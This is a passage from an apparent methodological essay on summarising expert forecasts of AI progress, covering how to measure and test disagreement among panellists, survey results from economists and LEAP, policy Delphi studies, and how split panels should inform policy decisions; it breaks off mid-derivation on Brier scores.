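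The argument for averaging quantiles is that the linear pool, which averages probabilities, can give too wide a forecast. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, show that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower forecast, and they found that it did better on professional forecasts of American growth and inflation. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting had shown in 2010 that averaging calibrated probabilities produces a forecast that is no longer calibrated. But experts are often overconfident, and the linear pool's extra width then helps to correct for this. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgement and found that averaged quantiles failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 28 of them. When a panel has two distant camps, the narrower forecast is hard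 to defend even if averaging quantiles works well in general, because it is concentrated where neither camp expects the answer to be.

Medians are a third option. Adamczewski used them for the survey of AI researchers because the curve is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years, though with very low confidence that this was an improvement. When the probabilities were averaged instead, the chance that machines could do every occupation didn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of researchers still gave low probabilities for very distant dates. Such a minority doesn't hold down the median, but the median can be unstable when experts split into opposing camps. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of researchers gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so a fairly small change in the size of either group could move the median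 a long way.

LEAP uses both approaches. Its experts give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for many quantities, and Murphy and colleagues report the median of each. From the median 25th percentile, they conclude that the median expert gives a 75% chance that AI will assist with at least 9% of American work hours in 2030. They also publish pooled distributions, which average the experts' whole forecasts. The pooled distributions are the safer summary when experts disagree widely. For example, a quarter of the experts expect drugs discovered by AI to bring in more than half of new drug revenue in 2040, while another quarter expect less than 10%.

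A pooled distribution can have two clear peaks even when the panel agrees. Ten economists who each thought growth was equally likely to be about 2% or about 6% would produce the same curve as the two camps in the table.

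## Testing whether the experts are split

A pooled forecast can have two peaks even when the experts agree, so checking whether they are split requires looking at their individual answers. The share of the panel's uncertainty that comes from disagreement is easy to calculate. Determining whether the experts who disagree form separate groups is harder, and with only ten experts a statistical test is often inconclusive.

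### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

The uncertainty in the published average, *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), equals the experts' average uncertainty plus the variance of their probabilities, which measures their disagreement. Expert *i*'s uncertainty about a scenario is *pᵢ* − *pᵢ*², so the panel's average uncertainty is *p̄* minus the average of *pᵢ*². The variance is the average of *pᵢ*² minus *p̄*². Adding the two cancels the average of *pᵢ*² and leaves *p̄* − *p̄*², or *p̄*(1 − *p̄*).

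In the split panel, disagreement makes up 58% of the uncertainty about rapid progress but none of the uncertainty about moderate progress, because all ten experts give it a 15% probability. An organiser who ran the calculation only for moderate progress would miss the split.

Entropy, another measure of uncertainty, covers the whole set of scenarios at once. To calculate it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign. The unit is the nat. Entropy is zero for an expert who is certain and 1.10 nats for one who gives three scenarios equal weight. The formula for disagreement is

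disagreement = entropy of the average weights − average entropy of the experts' weights.

The average weights of 42.5/15/42.5 have an entropy of 1.01 nats. In the split panel, each member's weights have an entropy of 0.61 nats, so disagreement is the difference, 0.40 nats. In the agreed panel, each member's weights have an entropy of 1.01 nats, so disagreement is zero. Disagreement between two equal camps can be at most 0.69 nats, which occurs when each camp rules out every future the other considers possible.

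The 0.40 nats is 39% of the total, whereas the variance formula gave 58% for rapid progress. Both figures are correct, but shares from the two formulas shouldn't be compared with each other.

### Why a large share doesn't prove there are camps

In this section, "the graded panel" means the ten experts described earlier, whose weights for slow progress ran from 0 to 85%. Their weights have the same mean and quartiles as the split panel's, but four of the experts hold intermediate views. The table compares the graded panel with the other panels and with a milder split, in which five experts give rapid progress 10% and five give it 75%.

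| Panel | Disagreement about rapid progress, share of variance | Disagreement about the whole set, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0% | 0 |
| Split, 5% and 80% | 58% | 0.40 |
| Milder split, 10% and 75% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Graded | 44% | 0.32 |

The graded panel disagrees slightly more than the milder split by both measures, although only the milder split has camps. Both formulas measure how far apart the experts' probabilities are, but not whether any fall in between. A large share is therefore evidence of spread, and detecting polarisation takes a different kind of test.

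### Looking for a gap

A histogram, the obvious place to start, counts how many experts answered 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Two camps appear as two humps with a gap between them, but wide bars can hide a gap and narrow bars can create false ones. Experts also tend to give round numbers, and if many of them answer 10, 20 or 50%, narrow bars will show peaks at those values even when opinion varies smoothly.

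The dip test, which the statisticians J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, measures how far the panel's answers are from a single-peaked distribution. Unlike a histogram, it doesn't depend on a choice of bar width. The test takes the curve showing what share of the panel answered at or below each probability and compares it with the closest such curve for a single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. For five experts at 5% and five at 80%, the dip is 0.25, the highest value possible. The analyst then checks how often the same number of answers, drawn at random from a uniform distribution, would produce a dip at least that large.

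The bimodality coefficient is quicker to calculate. It is

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis,

where skewness measures how lopsided the answers are and kurtosis measures how much a few distant answers dominate. An evenly spread range scores 0.56, and analysts usually take anything higher as a sign of two peaks. With the usual correction for small samples, the graded panel scores 0.41 and the split panel 0.57, so the coefficient gets both right, though the second only just. But four experts against four, in perfect camps, score only 0.48. Nine experts who agree and one who doesn't score 0.77, far more than five against five. The coefficient is a poor guide for an unlikely scenario, where most experts give low probabilities and a few give high ones.

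All of these methods are applied to one scenario at a time, so the results can hide which experts gave similar answers across all the scenarios. Suppose a panel of twelve experts splits into three camps of four, which give three scenarios probabilities of 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60 percent. A second panel of twelve splits into six pairs, one for each possible order of the same three numbers. In both panels, four experts give each scenario 60%, four give it 30% and four give it 10%, so the histograms are identical.

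Clustering avoids this by comparing whole sets of weights. The analyst measures the distance between each pair of experts, for example as the number of percentage points one would have to move to match the other (75 points between the two halves of the split panel). A program then groups experts whose weights are close. However, the common programs return as many groups as the analyst requests. If the analyst requested two, a program would divide the graded panel down the middle into groups averaging 12% and 73% for slow progress, which would look like a split. Before calling such groups camps, the analyst should check that few experts lie near the boundary and that the groups give different reasons for their answers.

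### What ten experts can and can't show

Suppose opinion in a profession is spread evenly from 5% to 80%, and an organiser picks ten people at random. When their answers are sorted, there is a 16% chance that two neighbouring answers will be at least 25 points apart, even though the profession has no such gap.

Small panels can also miss real camps. If a fifth of the profession belongs to a minority camp, a random panel of ten has a 38% chance of including at most one of its members, and a lone member would look like an eccentric. If the panel includes two, with eight experts at 5% and two at 80%, the dip is only 0.10, which ten answers from an evenly spread range can easily reach by chance. The same proportions among a hundred experts would be strong evidence of two groups.

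Panel size also affects simpler measures of consensus. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (2015), Birko, Dove and Özdemir simulated three-round panels of 6 to 50 experts who rated questions from 1 to 10. Changing only the number of experts moved the typical interquartile range by up to 3.6 points. Of the nine measures tested, the interquartile range was by far the most sensitive to panel size, so using a fixed cutoff for it to define consensus may lead to different conclusions for panels of different sizes. The first-round answers in the simulation were random, so the effect may be smaller in real panels.

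The simulation also varied how readily experts conformed. This strongly affected most of the measures, including the plain share of experts who chose the most popular rating, but hardly changed the interquartile range, probably because the simulated experts moved towards the nearest cluster instead of the panel's average. Two camps can each become tighter this way without moving closer to each other, so some measures of agreement can rise while the panel remains split.

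Birko and colleagues treat disagreement as several local agreements. In their simulation, a cluster is a group of ratings within three neighbouring points on the scale. A smaller cluster counts only if it has at least a set fraction of the largest cluster's members, and they suggest half or more. That is reasonable for a simulation, but the rule would not count two dissenters against eight as a cluster, and a reader of AI forecasts might well want to know about those two.

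For a panel of ten, it is probably best to skip the tests and print all ten sets of weights, which fit in a small table. A test is also unnecessary when the organisers deliberately recruit two opposed groups, as in the adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters. Tests become useful with larger panels, where no reader can take in every answer.

### What 69 economists expected

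The economic survey that borrowed LEAP's three scenarios is large enough for this test. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists, AI company staff and AI policy researchers between October 2025 and February 2026, and about 3% completed the survey. It took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, the team had 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

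The economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team gave more weight to the underrepresented groups. That corrects for experience and continent, but it can't correct for whatever else makes someone willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI. These were the economists' answers:

| Scenario for 2030 | Mean | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 38.3% | 16.8–60.0% |
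| Moderate | 47.4% | 50.0% | 31.5–64.5% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 10.0% | 6.7–20.0% |

A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a probability below about 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. They disagreed a lot, but their answers could be distributed in very different ways between and beyond these quartiles. The middle half might be spread evenly, or most of them might be close to 17% or 60%, with hardly anyone in between. Depending on the distribution, disagreement could make up anywhere from 10% to 60% of the uncertainty about slow progress.

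Karger and colleagues also print a histogram and a smoothed curve for each scenario, which is more than most panels offer, but they discuss only how widely the answers vary. A wide histogram is evidence of separate camps only if it also has a gap. The published results therefore show that the economists' answers are spread out, but not that they are polarised. It would take little extra work to run a dip test on the 69 answers for each scenario and then cluster the economists' full sets of weights.

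For rapid progress, the interquartile range is much narrower, but it can't show a group that makes up less than a quarter of the panel. The mean is higher than the median, so some economists must have given answers well above 10%. Whether they form a group matters to anyone preparing for rapid progress, because a few dissenters might know something the others don't.

### Splitting the uncertainty into four parts

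Economists could disagree about future growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect different effects from the same progress. Karger and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of disagreement. They asked each economist for 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of growth, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress.

The team fitted a bell curve to each set of three numbers. They had no such ranges for slow or moderate progress, so they combined those two scenarios and worked out what each economist must expect in them to be consistent with her other answers. For example, an economist who expects growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance, must expect about 2.4% in the combined scenario.

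They then averaged the curves across economists. The result is equivalent to drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from her curve for that scenario. An economist who thinks rapid progress likely is drawn more often when the scenario is rapid. The variance of the final growth rate has four parts, which the paper reports for several outcomes:

| Source of uncertainty | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
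|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's doubt about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the uncertainty about growth in 2030 is within-expert uncertainty, meaning that each economist is unsure what growth will be even assuming a particular pace of AI progress. Their median forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid. But under rapid progress, the typical economist's range was 1.2% to 5.5%, which overlaps heavily with the other scenarios.

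Disagreement makes up only 16.4% of the total, and nearly all of it is about growth in a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ much more over what highly capable AI would do to the economy than over how fast AI will progress. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast slightly higher growth and lower labour force participation, but their forecasts overlapped a great deal with everyone else's.

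The 0.3% measures how much the economists' disagreement about the pace of AI affects their forecasts of growth, so its small size doesn't mean that they agree about the pace. It is the variance of their probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the gap in average expected growth between rapid progress and the other scenarios. The published figures imply a gap of only about one percentage point. If the economists had expected rapid progress to make no difference to growth, the figure would be zero however much they disagreed about AI.

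The two bottom rows provide some information about camps. Both are multiplied by the same squared gap, so their ratio is the same as in the simple formula for a single scenario. Disagreement makes up about 6% of the economists' uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid, compared with 58% in the split panel. The economists in the calculation therefore can't be split into two large, distant camps, though there could still be a small camp. If a tenth of the panel gave rapid progress 40% and everyone else gave it about 11%, the mean would be 14% and the share would again be 6%.

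### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two come from models in which growth reaches about 18% and 30% a year. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham attributes the disagreement to different expectations about AI capabilities rather than different views about economics.

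The list gives some support to this view. Daron Acemoglu, who made the low estimate of 0.07 points, assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. The 18% comes from a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI can do every task within 20 years. If Acemoglu expected that, his estimate would presumably be much higher.

But economists can also disagree while using the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's method and got a median of 0.68 points, nearly ten times his figure. The difference is partly about what AI can do and partly about how much of it firms will find profitable to use. A published estimate may also differ from what its author believes. Ege Erdil has said he doesn't expect 30% growth over the next ten years, though he is the lead author on the model that produces it.

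The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different groups. Cunningham is comparing forecasts that include explosive growth, while Karger and colleagues surveyed economists who mostly don't expect it even if AI outperforms people at most tasks. If those economists had thought that rapid progress would add 15 percentage points to growth instead of one, roughly as in Korinek and Suh's scenario, the same differences over the pace of AI would contribute more than 200 times as much variance. That would be about four times as much as their present disagreement about economic effects contributes. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may not capture the most extreme views in the industry, and that the historical growth figures shown in the survey may have pulled forecasts towards past rates.

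They also acknowledge that the scenarios combine very different abilities. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress may have different AI in mind. One may assume excellent software but clumsy robots while the other assumes excellent robots too, or one may imagine AI that barely meets the description while the other imagines AI that goes far beyond it. If their growth forecasts differ, the method counts this as disagreement about the economy, although it is partly about AI. The team thinks the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. This reasoning addresses different assumptions about robots better than different assumptions about how far AI exceeds the description.

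Combining slow and moderate progress causes a similar problem, because the economists' weights differ most on those two scenarios. If two economists both accept the panel's median for each scenario, one who answers 60/30/10 should expect growth of about 2.2% in the combined scenario, and one who answers 15/75/10 should expect about 2.5%. The method attributes that difference to economics, though it comes entirely from their views on the pace of AI. But even if the panel were split evenly between those two answers, the difference would account for only about 6% of the disagreement that the paper attributes to economic effects, so the main finding still holds.

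The treatment of inconsistent answers is more worrying. The team left 11% to 21% of economists out of the calculation, depending on the question and date, because no possible forecast for slow and moderate progress would fit their other answers. For example, an economist might give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect growth of 4% if it happens and 2.5% overall, which means she must expect 1.5% otherwise. Her uncertainty about which scenario will occur gives her overall forecast a standard deviation of at least 1.2 points, so her answers contradict each other if the range she gives implies a standard deviation of only half a point.

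These contradictions are most likely among economists who think rapid progress is fairly probable and would change growth a lot. Removing those economists probably makes the pace of AI look less important than it is. A contradiction can also come from a badly fitting bell curve rather than from the economist. Publishing the scenario weights of the excluded economists would show whether they were unusual.

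### LEAP's 51%

Murphy and colleagues made a simpler calculation for LEAP and found much more disagreement. Across all the questions on which experts gave a range, individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. These figures exclude the scenario question, because experts gave only a single percentage for each scenario.

The overall figure combines questions with different patterns. Disagreement between experts made up 59% of total uncertainty about the share of new drug revenue in 2030 that will come from drugs discovered by AI, and 47% for the share of taxi-app trips in driverless cars. On the share of working hours that AI will assist, disagreement rose from 35% of total uncertainty for 2025 to 47% for 2030. Total uncertainty rose too, so the standard deviation between experts grew from about 3 percentage points for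 2025 to 15 for 2030.

The questions and methods behind LEAP's 51% and the economists' 16% differ too much to show that LEAP's experts are three times as divided. American growth has a long record, which gives forecasters a common starting point, whereas drugs discovered by AI have almost none. LEAP also asked only for the middle half of each expert's range, so Murphy and colleagues had to extrapolate the rest, and they warn that the results may be less reliable there. Extreme outcomes have a large effect on variance, so a different assumption about them could noticeably change the 51%. Any such share can also be the same for a panel split into camps and a panel without them.

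### When the average hardly moves

Repeating a question shows whether opinion has changed, but the average can hide changes too. In mid-2025, LEAP asked experts how important AI would be to society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts spread their probabilities over the levels. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked again and compared the answers of people who responded both times.

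The experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 levels, from 7.86 to 8.06, but many individual forecasts changed by much more. About a quarter of all matched participants changed their forecast by more than one level, with 15% raising it and 11% lowering it. These large changes mostly cancelled out. If each were a level and a half, together they would raise the group's average by only 0.06 levels.

There were also signs of convergence, as the share of matched experts who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. That is hard to reconcile with a panel splitting into extremes, but doesn't rule it out, because nearly half the experts still favoured another level. The experts would have moved further apart if those who raised their forecasts had started high and those who lowered them had started low, and closer together if the reverse were true. The average rise is compatible with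 both, but a chart of each person's two answers would show which happened.

Some of the movement may not be a change of opinion, as is also the case between Delphi rounds. To measure this, LEAP could ask a small group the same question again after two or three weeks, when little about AI is likely to have changed. If one in ten of them also moved by more than a level, much of the 15% and 11% would be noise.

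## Reporting a split panel and using it in decisions

A minister who has no reason to trust any of the ten experts more than the others can use the panel's average as her own probability. Suppose she must make a final decision today on whether to set up an income scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI. The scheme costs €4 billion and prevents €10 billion of losses if progress is rapid, but none otherwise. At the panel's average of a 42.5% chance of rapid progress, it prevents €4.25 billion of losses on average, slightly more than it costs, so she should go ahead.

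The minister should make the same decision whether the panel agrees or is split. On the split panel, five members expect the scheme to prevent €8 billion of losses and five expect it to prevent €0.5 billion, which also averages €4.25 billion. The same holds for any one-off choice whose results depend only on which scenario occurs, because averaging the experts' expected results gives the same answer as calculating the expected result from their average probabilities. The two methods still agree if a cautious minister gives large losses more weight. A minister who dislikes acting on odds that experts dispute, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion, might treat the two panels differently, but then she would no longer be using the average as her own belief.

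Few government decisions are this simple. Most depend on several forecasts at once, and ministers can often postpone or revise them.

### When one forecast depends on another

Suppose the organisers also ask how likely a financial crisis is if AI progress is rapid. The five experts who put the chance of rapid progress at 5% answer 20%, and the five who put it at 80% answer 60%. The first group's answers imply a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.20) of rapid progress followed by a crisis, and the second group's imply a 48% chance (0.80 × 0.60). The average across all ten experts is 24.5%.

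A reader who has only the published averages, 42.5% for rapid progress and 40% for a crisis given rapid progress, would multiply them and get 17%. If such a crisis would cost a state guarantee fund €100 billion, the fund's expected loss is €17 billion by this calculation and €24.5 billion by the first method.

The 7.5-point gap is the covariance between the two sets of answers, which measures how far experts who give a high answer to one question also give a high answer to the other. If the camps swapped their answers about the crisis, the published averages would stay the same, but the chance of rapid progress followed by a crisis would be 9.5%. So the organisers should multiply each expert's two answers together before averaging across experts.

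As with the AI treaty in the earlier example, the 24.5% implies a 58% chance of a crisis once rapid progress has arrived. This is higher than the experts' average answer of 40% because rapid progress would be evidence for the camp that expected it, and that camp also thinks a crisis more likely. But being right about AI doesn't necessarily make someone a good judge of financial stability. A minister who thinks the two skills are unrelated could reasonably use 40%, which gives 17% instead of 24.5%. She can't see that she has this choice unless the report shows how the experts' answers about AI progress relate to their answers about a crisis.

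### Waiting to see which camp is right

Suppose the minister can postpone the income scheme for a year, and the organisers have asked the experts how likely it is that AI systems will be completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own by then. The camp that expects slow progress gives this early sign a 10% chance, and the other camp gives it 70%.

The minister starts by trusting the two camps equally and uses Raiffa's rule to adjust their weights when news arrives. If the sign appears, the weights shift to a ratio of 10 to 70, or 12.5% and 87.5%. Her probability of rapid progress becomes 0.125 × 5% + 0.875 × 80%, or about 71%. If the sign doesn't appear, the ratio is 90 to 30 and her probability falls to 24%.

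Suppose all ten experts on the agreed panel give the sign a 40% chance. Whether or not it appears, none of them will have forecast it better than the others, so the minister will have no reason to trust any of them more than before.

| | Agreed panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress today | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Chance if the sign appears | 42.5% | 71% |
| Chance if it doesn't | 42.5% | 24% |
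| Expected gain from starting the scheme now | €0.25 billion | €0.25 billion |
| Expected gain from waiting, then deciding | €0.25 billion | €1.2 billion |

With the split panel, the minister would start the scheme only if the sign appeared, which has a 40% chance. The scheme would then cost €4 billion and prevent about €7.1 billion of losses on average. Waiting is worth nearly €1 billion more than starting now, so she should wait unless the delay would cost more than that. With the agreed panel, which has the same average, waiting gains nothing, so she has no reason to delay.

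In these figures, each expert's own weights stay fixed, so the news only changes how much the minister trusts each camp. A real sign would probably also make individual experts on both panels think rapid progress more likely. The 71% would then be too low, and waiting would have some value on the agreed panel too.

Sarma and colleagues recommend plans of this kind, with explicit triggers for reassessing them. Their examples of triggers include AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. They would let some policies, such as help for displaced workers, follow observed effects on jobs. But they point out that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, which would leave little time to prepare after a trigger. A good trigger therefore has to come early. It also helps if the camps give it very different probabilities,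 because we can't learn which camp to trust from an event that both consider 40% likely.

A minister may also need a policy that she can defend to both camps. Starting the scheme now loses €3.5 billion on average by the first camp's figures and gains €4 billion by the second's. If she tells parliament that experts see a 42.5% chance of rapid progress, half of those experts could truthfully reply that they advised against the scheme. A cheaper first step, such as passing the law now and funding it later, might be worthwhile on both sets of weights, but she can check this only if the report includes both. The appliedAI Institute's 20 measures for all three of its futures would be worthwhile on both sets, provided they pay off in each future.

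### Methods that keep the disagreement

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions that have no single correct answer. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method aims to bring out the full range of expert opinion and the assumptions behind it. Organisers recruit people with different views and ask them how likely, desirable, feasible and important various policies are.

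Asking about desirability separately is useful because people who accept the same forecast may still want different policies. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Their disagreement might persist even if more evidence about AI settled a dispute over probabilities.

The Finnish futures researcher Petri Tapio developed the disaggregative policy Delphi, which turns a panel's disagreement into scenarios. In *Climate and traffic*, Tapio (2002) ran a two-round Delphi on carbon dioxide policy for Finnish transport. He used cluster analysis to group the numerical answers of various interest groups, added their arguments to the clusters, and formed scenarios from the six resulting clusters. In *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, Tapio (2003) explains that he developed the method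 because researchers who choose scenarios by their own judgement may follow their own views and oversimplify what the panel said.

In most AI panels, organisers write the scenarios and experts then weigh them. Tapio's method reverses this order, so a group of experts who expected AI to stand still would get their own scenario instead of having to choose "slow". The researcher still has to use judgement to decide how many clusters to form and which answers to compare.

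It is also hard to give numbers and arguments equal influence. *The unholy marriage?*, a review of seven disaggregative policy Delphis in Finland between 1999 and 2008, found that only one fully integrated the two. In the other six, one kind of material dominated, although the other still contributed to the scenarios. Organisers of an AI panel could face the same difficulty if experts gave similar weights to the scenarios for unrelated reasons.

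A simpler approach than clustering all the answers is to find individual statements that still divide the panel and write a scenario for each side. Schmalz (2020), a guide to building scenarios with the Delphi method, notes that such statements may provide valuable results. For AI, one might be that progress will continue without larger training runs. This approach can miss how opinions on different statements go together.

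Experts who give different probabilities can also agree in their reasoning. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, studied panels of six senior experts on sports training, who rated statements and justified their ratings. They counted a statement as "conditional consensus" if the ratings varied but the experts' reasons agreed on when it holds. Similarly, both halves of the split panel might agree that progress will be rapid if AI can automate AI research by 2028, and disagree only about whether it can. If the report included this condition, the minister would know what to watch. However, a single facilitator decided every such case in the study, so anyone using this method should have a second person classify the reasons independently.

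### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

Ojanen and colleagues ran what they believe is the first policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first round. Nineteen people, including seven newcomers, answered the second, so 29 took part in total. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and non-governmental organisations. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

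The clearest tension was between what the experts wanted and what they expected. In the first round, 86% considered strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only about 27% considered them likely, so more than half the panel must have wanted such institutions without expecting them. The experts felt similarly about giving citizens a formal role in AI policy. 81% thought AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. If the experts had given only probabilities, their answers would have shown this pessimism but not that the pessimists wanted a different outcome.

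The experts agreed more about enforcement. When they rated what would keep the AI Act (the EU's main AI law) up to date, 84% said it was important to give the authorities enough resources, while 50% said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Eighty percent also rejected continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of industry respondents may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation.

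The experts' comments also showed a split behind ratings that looked like strong agreement. The experts rated the risks from AI over the next two decades from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme), and the average was 3.95 with an interquartile range of zero. But some were thinking of harm to society in the near or medium term, while others were worried about threats to humanity's long-term survival, so two experts could both answer 4 and want governments to do quite different things.

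The study's consensus labels can also mislead. Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus mainly by the share of answers on two neighbouring points of the scale. They reported high consensus that severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years were "neutral to unlikely", because 41% of respondents chose "neutral" and 41% chose "unlikely". Respondents were more divided on whether such restrictions were desirable, with 48% in favour and 24% against. The study labelled this low consensus on "desirable to neutral", which leaves out those who were opposed.

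Ojanen and colleagues found more consensus, or at least more neutrality, than they had anticipated, and they valued the comments for revealing what the ratings didn't show. They conclude that the policy Delphi is uniquely suited to AI governance, but this goes further than their evidence because they had no conventional Delphi to compare it with. They also gave the second-round panel only general findings from the first round and didn't ask anyone to revise an answer. The study is a useful record of opinion in mid-2024, but it can't show which disagreements would have remained after the panelists exchanged arguments.

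### A template for the split panel

A report on a split panel should give the average to readers who need one number and describe the camps for everyone else. For the ten experts in the running example, it could contain the following (the reasons are invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | The exact question and the full text of the three scenarios |
| Experts | Ten, all of whom answered every round |
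| Mean | Slow 42.5%, moderate 15%, rapid 42.5% |
| Chart | A triangular plot, or a histogram for each scenario |
| Camps | Five experts at 80/15/5 and five at 5/15/80, with nobody in between |
| Reasons | First camp: larger training runs are bringing smaller gains. Second camp: AI is beginning to automate AI research |
| Early sign | Multiweek software projects within a year: 10% in the first camp, 70% in the second |
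| Individual answers | A file with one row per expert and no names |

One sentence is enough to report the split in a press release: "Half of the ten experts give rapid progress an 80% chance and half give it 5%, for an average of 42.5%."

In a triangular plot, each corner stands for certainty about one scenario and each expert is a dot. The more weight an expert gives a scenario, the closer her dot is to that scenario's corner. The split panel would be two stacks of five dots, one near the "slow" corner and one near the "rapid" corner. The agreed panel would be a single stack midway between them. A panel with the same average but opinions spread evenly between the two extremes would be a line of dots running from near one corner to near the other. A triangle can show only three scenarios, so a longer list needs histograms.

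Organisers who expect to find camps may see them in any wide range of answers. If the chart shows no gap, they should write in the entry for camps that answers range widely and form no clear groups.

Printing two camps side by side can also make a small minority look like half the profession. Suppose 38 of 40 experts give rapid progress a 5% probability and two give it 80%. The average is 8.75%, and the report should print each camp's size next to its weights. Camp size depends partly on whom the organisers invited and who agreed to take part, so it isn't the probability that the camp is right. The two dissenters' reasons are still worth printing. If the camps gave the early sign the same 10% and 70% probabilities as before and it appeared, the panel's probability of rapid progress would rise from 8.75% to about 25%.

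Publishing individual answers may reveal who gave them. The second round of the European study had only one respondent from industry, so a data file listing each person's sector would have exposed all of that respondent's answers to anyone who knew who it was. Ojanen and colleagues also number the experts they quote, and they quote some of them several times. This lets readers follow one expert's reasoning, but it gives people who work with that expert more clues to who it is.

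With a small panel, organisers can publish the weights without the experts' jobs, countries or employers, and paraphrase distinctive comments. Readers then can't check whether, say, one camp consists mostly of people who work for AI companies, but the organisers could report that pattern in words if the groups are large enough. They should tell the experts before the first round exactly what they will publish, because people may answer less frankly if they fear their employer will recognise them.

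### Forecasts kept separate by author

These privacy problems don't arise when forecasters agree to be named. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, doesn't run a Delphi panel, but it reports its authors' forecasts separately. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each gave a median date for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An average would have shown the move towards earlier dates but hidden the remaining two-year gap between them.

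*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, also explains why its three forecasters differ. They extrapolated from three trends: how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the software tasks that AI can do. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and a model combined the results separately for each of them. They then adjusted the results by judgement. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model because the three methods agreed. Lifland moved the date for an automated coder later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. A reader who thinks data shortages are unlikely therefore has a reason to question Lifland's later date.

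The forecasts then changed sharply. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The earlier forecasts were reported separately, so readers can tell that the gap closed mainly because Lifland's forecast moved further.

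This agreement is weaker evidence than six separate forecasts would normally be. The forecasters name the same METR report as the biggest reason for the change. They also influence one another. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo chose a slower trend for one of his inputs partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher. Keeping forecasts separate helps readers see this kind of dependence, though it doesn't remove it.

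The group's summary gives a 35–65% chance that a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. The range is more informative than its midpoint of 50% because it shows some uncertainty about the odds. But it can't show whether the authors are split into camps, so such a summary should also list the six figures with their authors' names.

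Six colleagues on one project can't represent all informed opinion either. Mowshowitz, who also expects AI to advance much faster in 2027, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%, but not by much.

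## Checking the forecasts against what happened

People usually grade a probability forecast with the Brier score once they know the outcome. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

If progress turns out rapid, the split panel's mean scores 0.33 for that scenario, while the ten experts' scores average 0.47. Some algebra shows why the mean does better whenever experts disagree. Each expert's error is the mean's error plus her own distance from the mean. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part, plus twice their product. Averaged over the panel, the products cancel, because the distances above and below the mean add up to zero. This leaves

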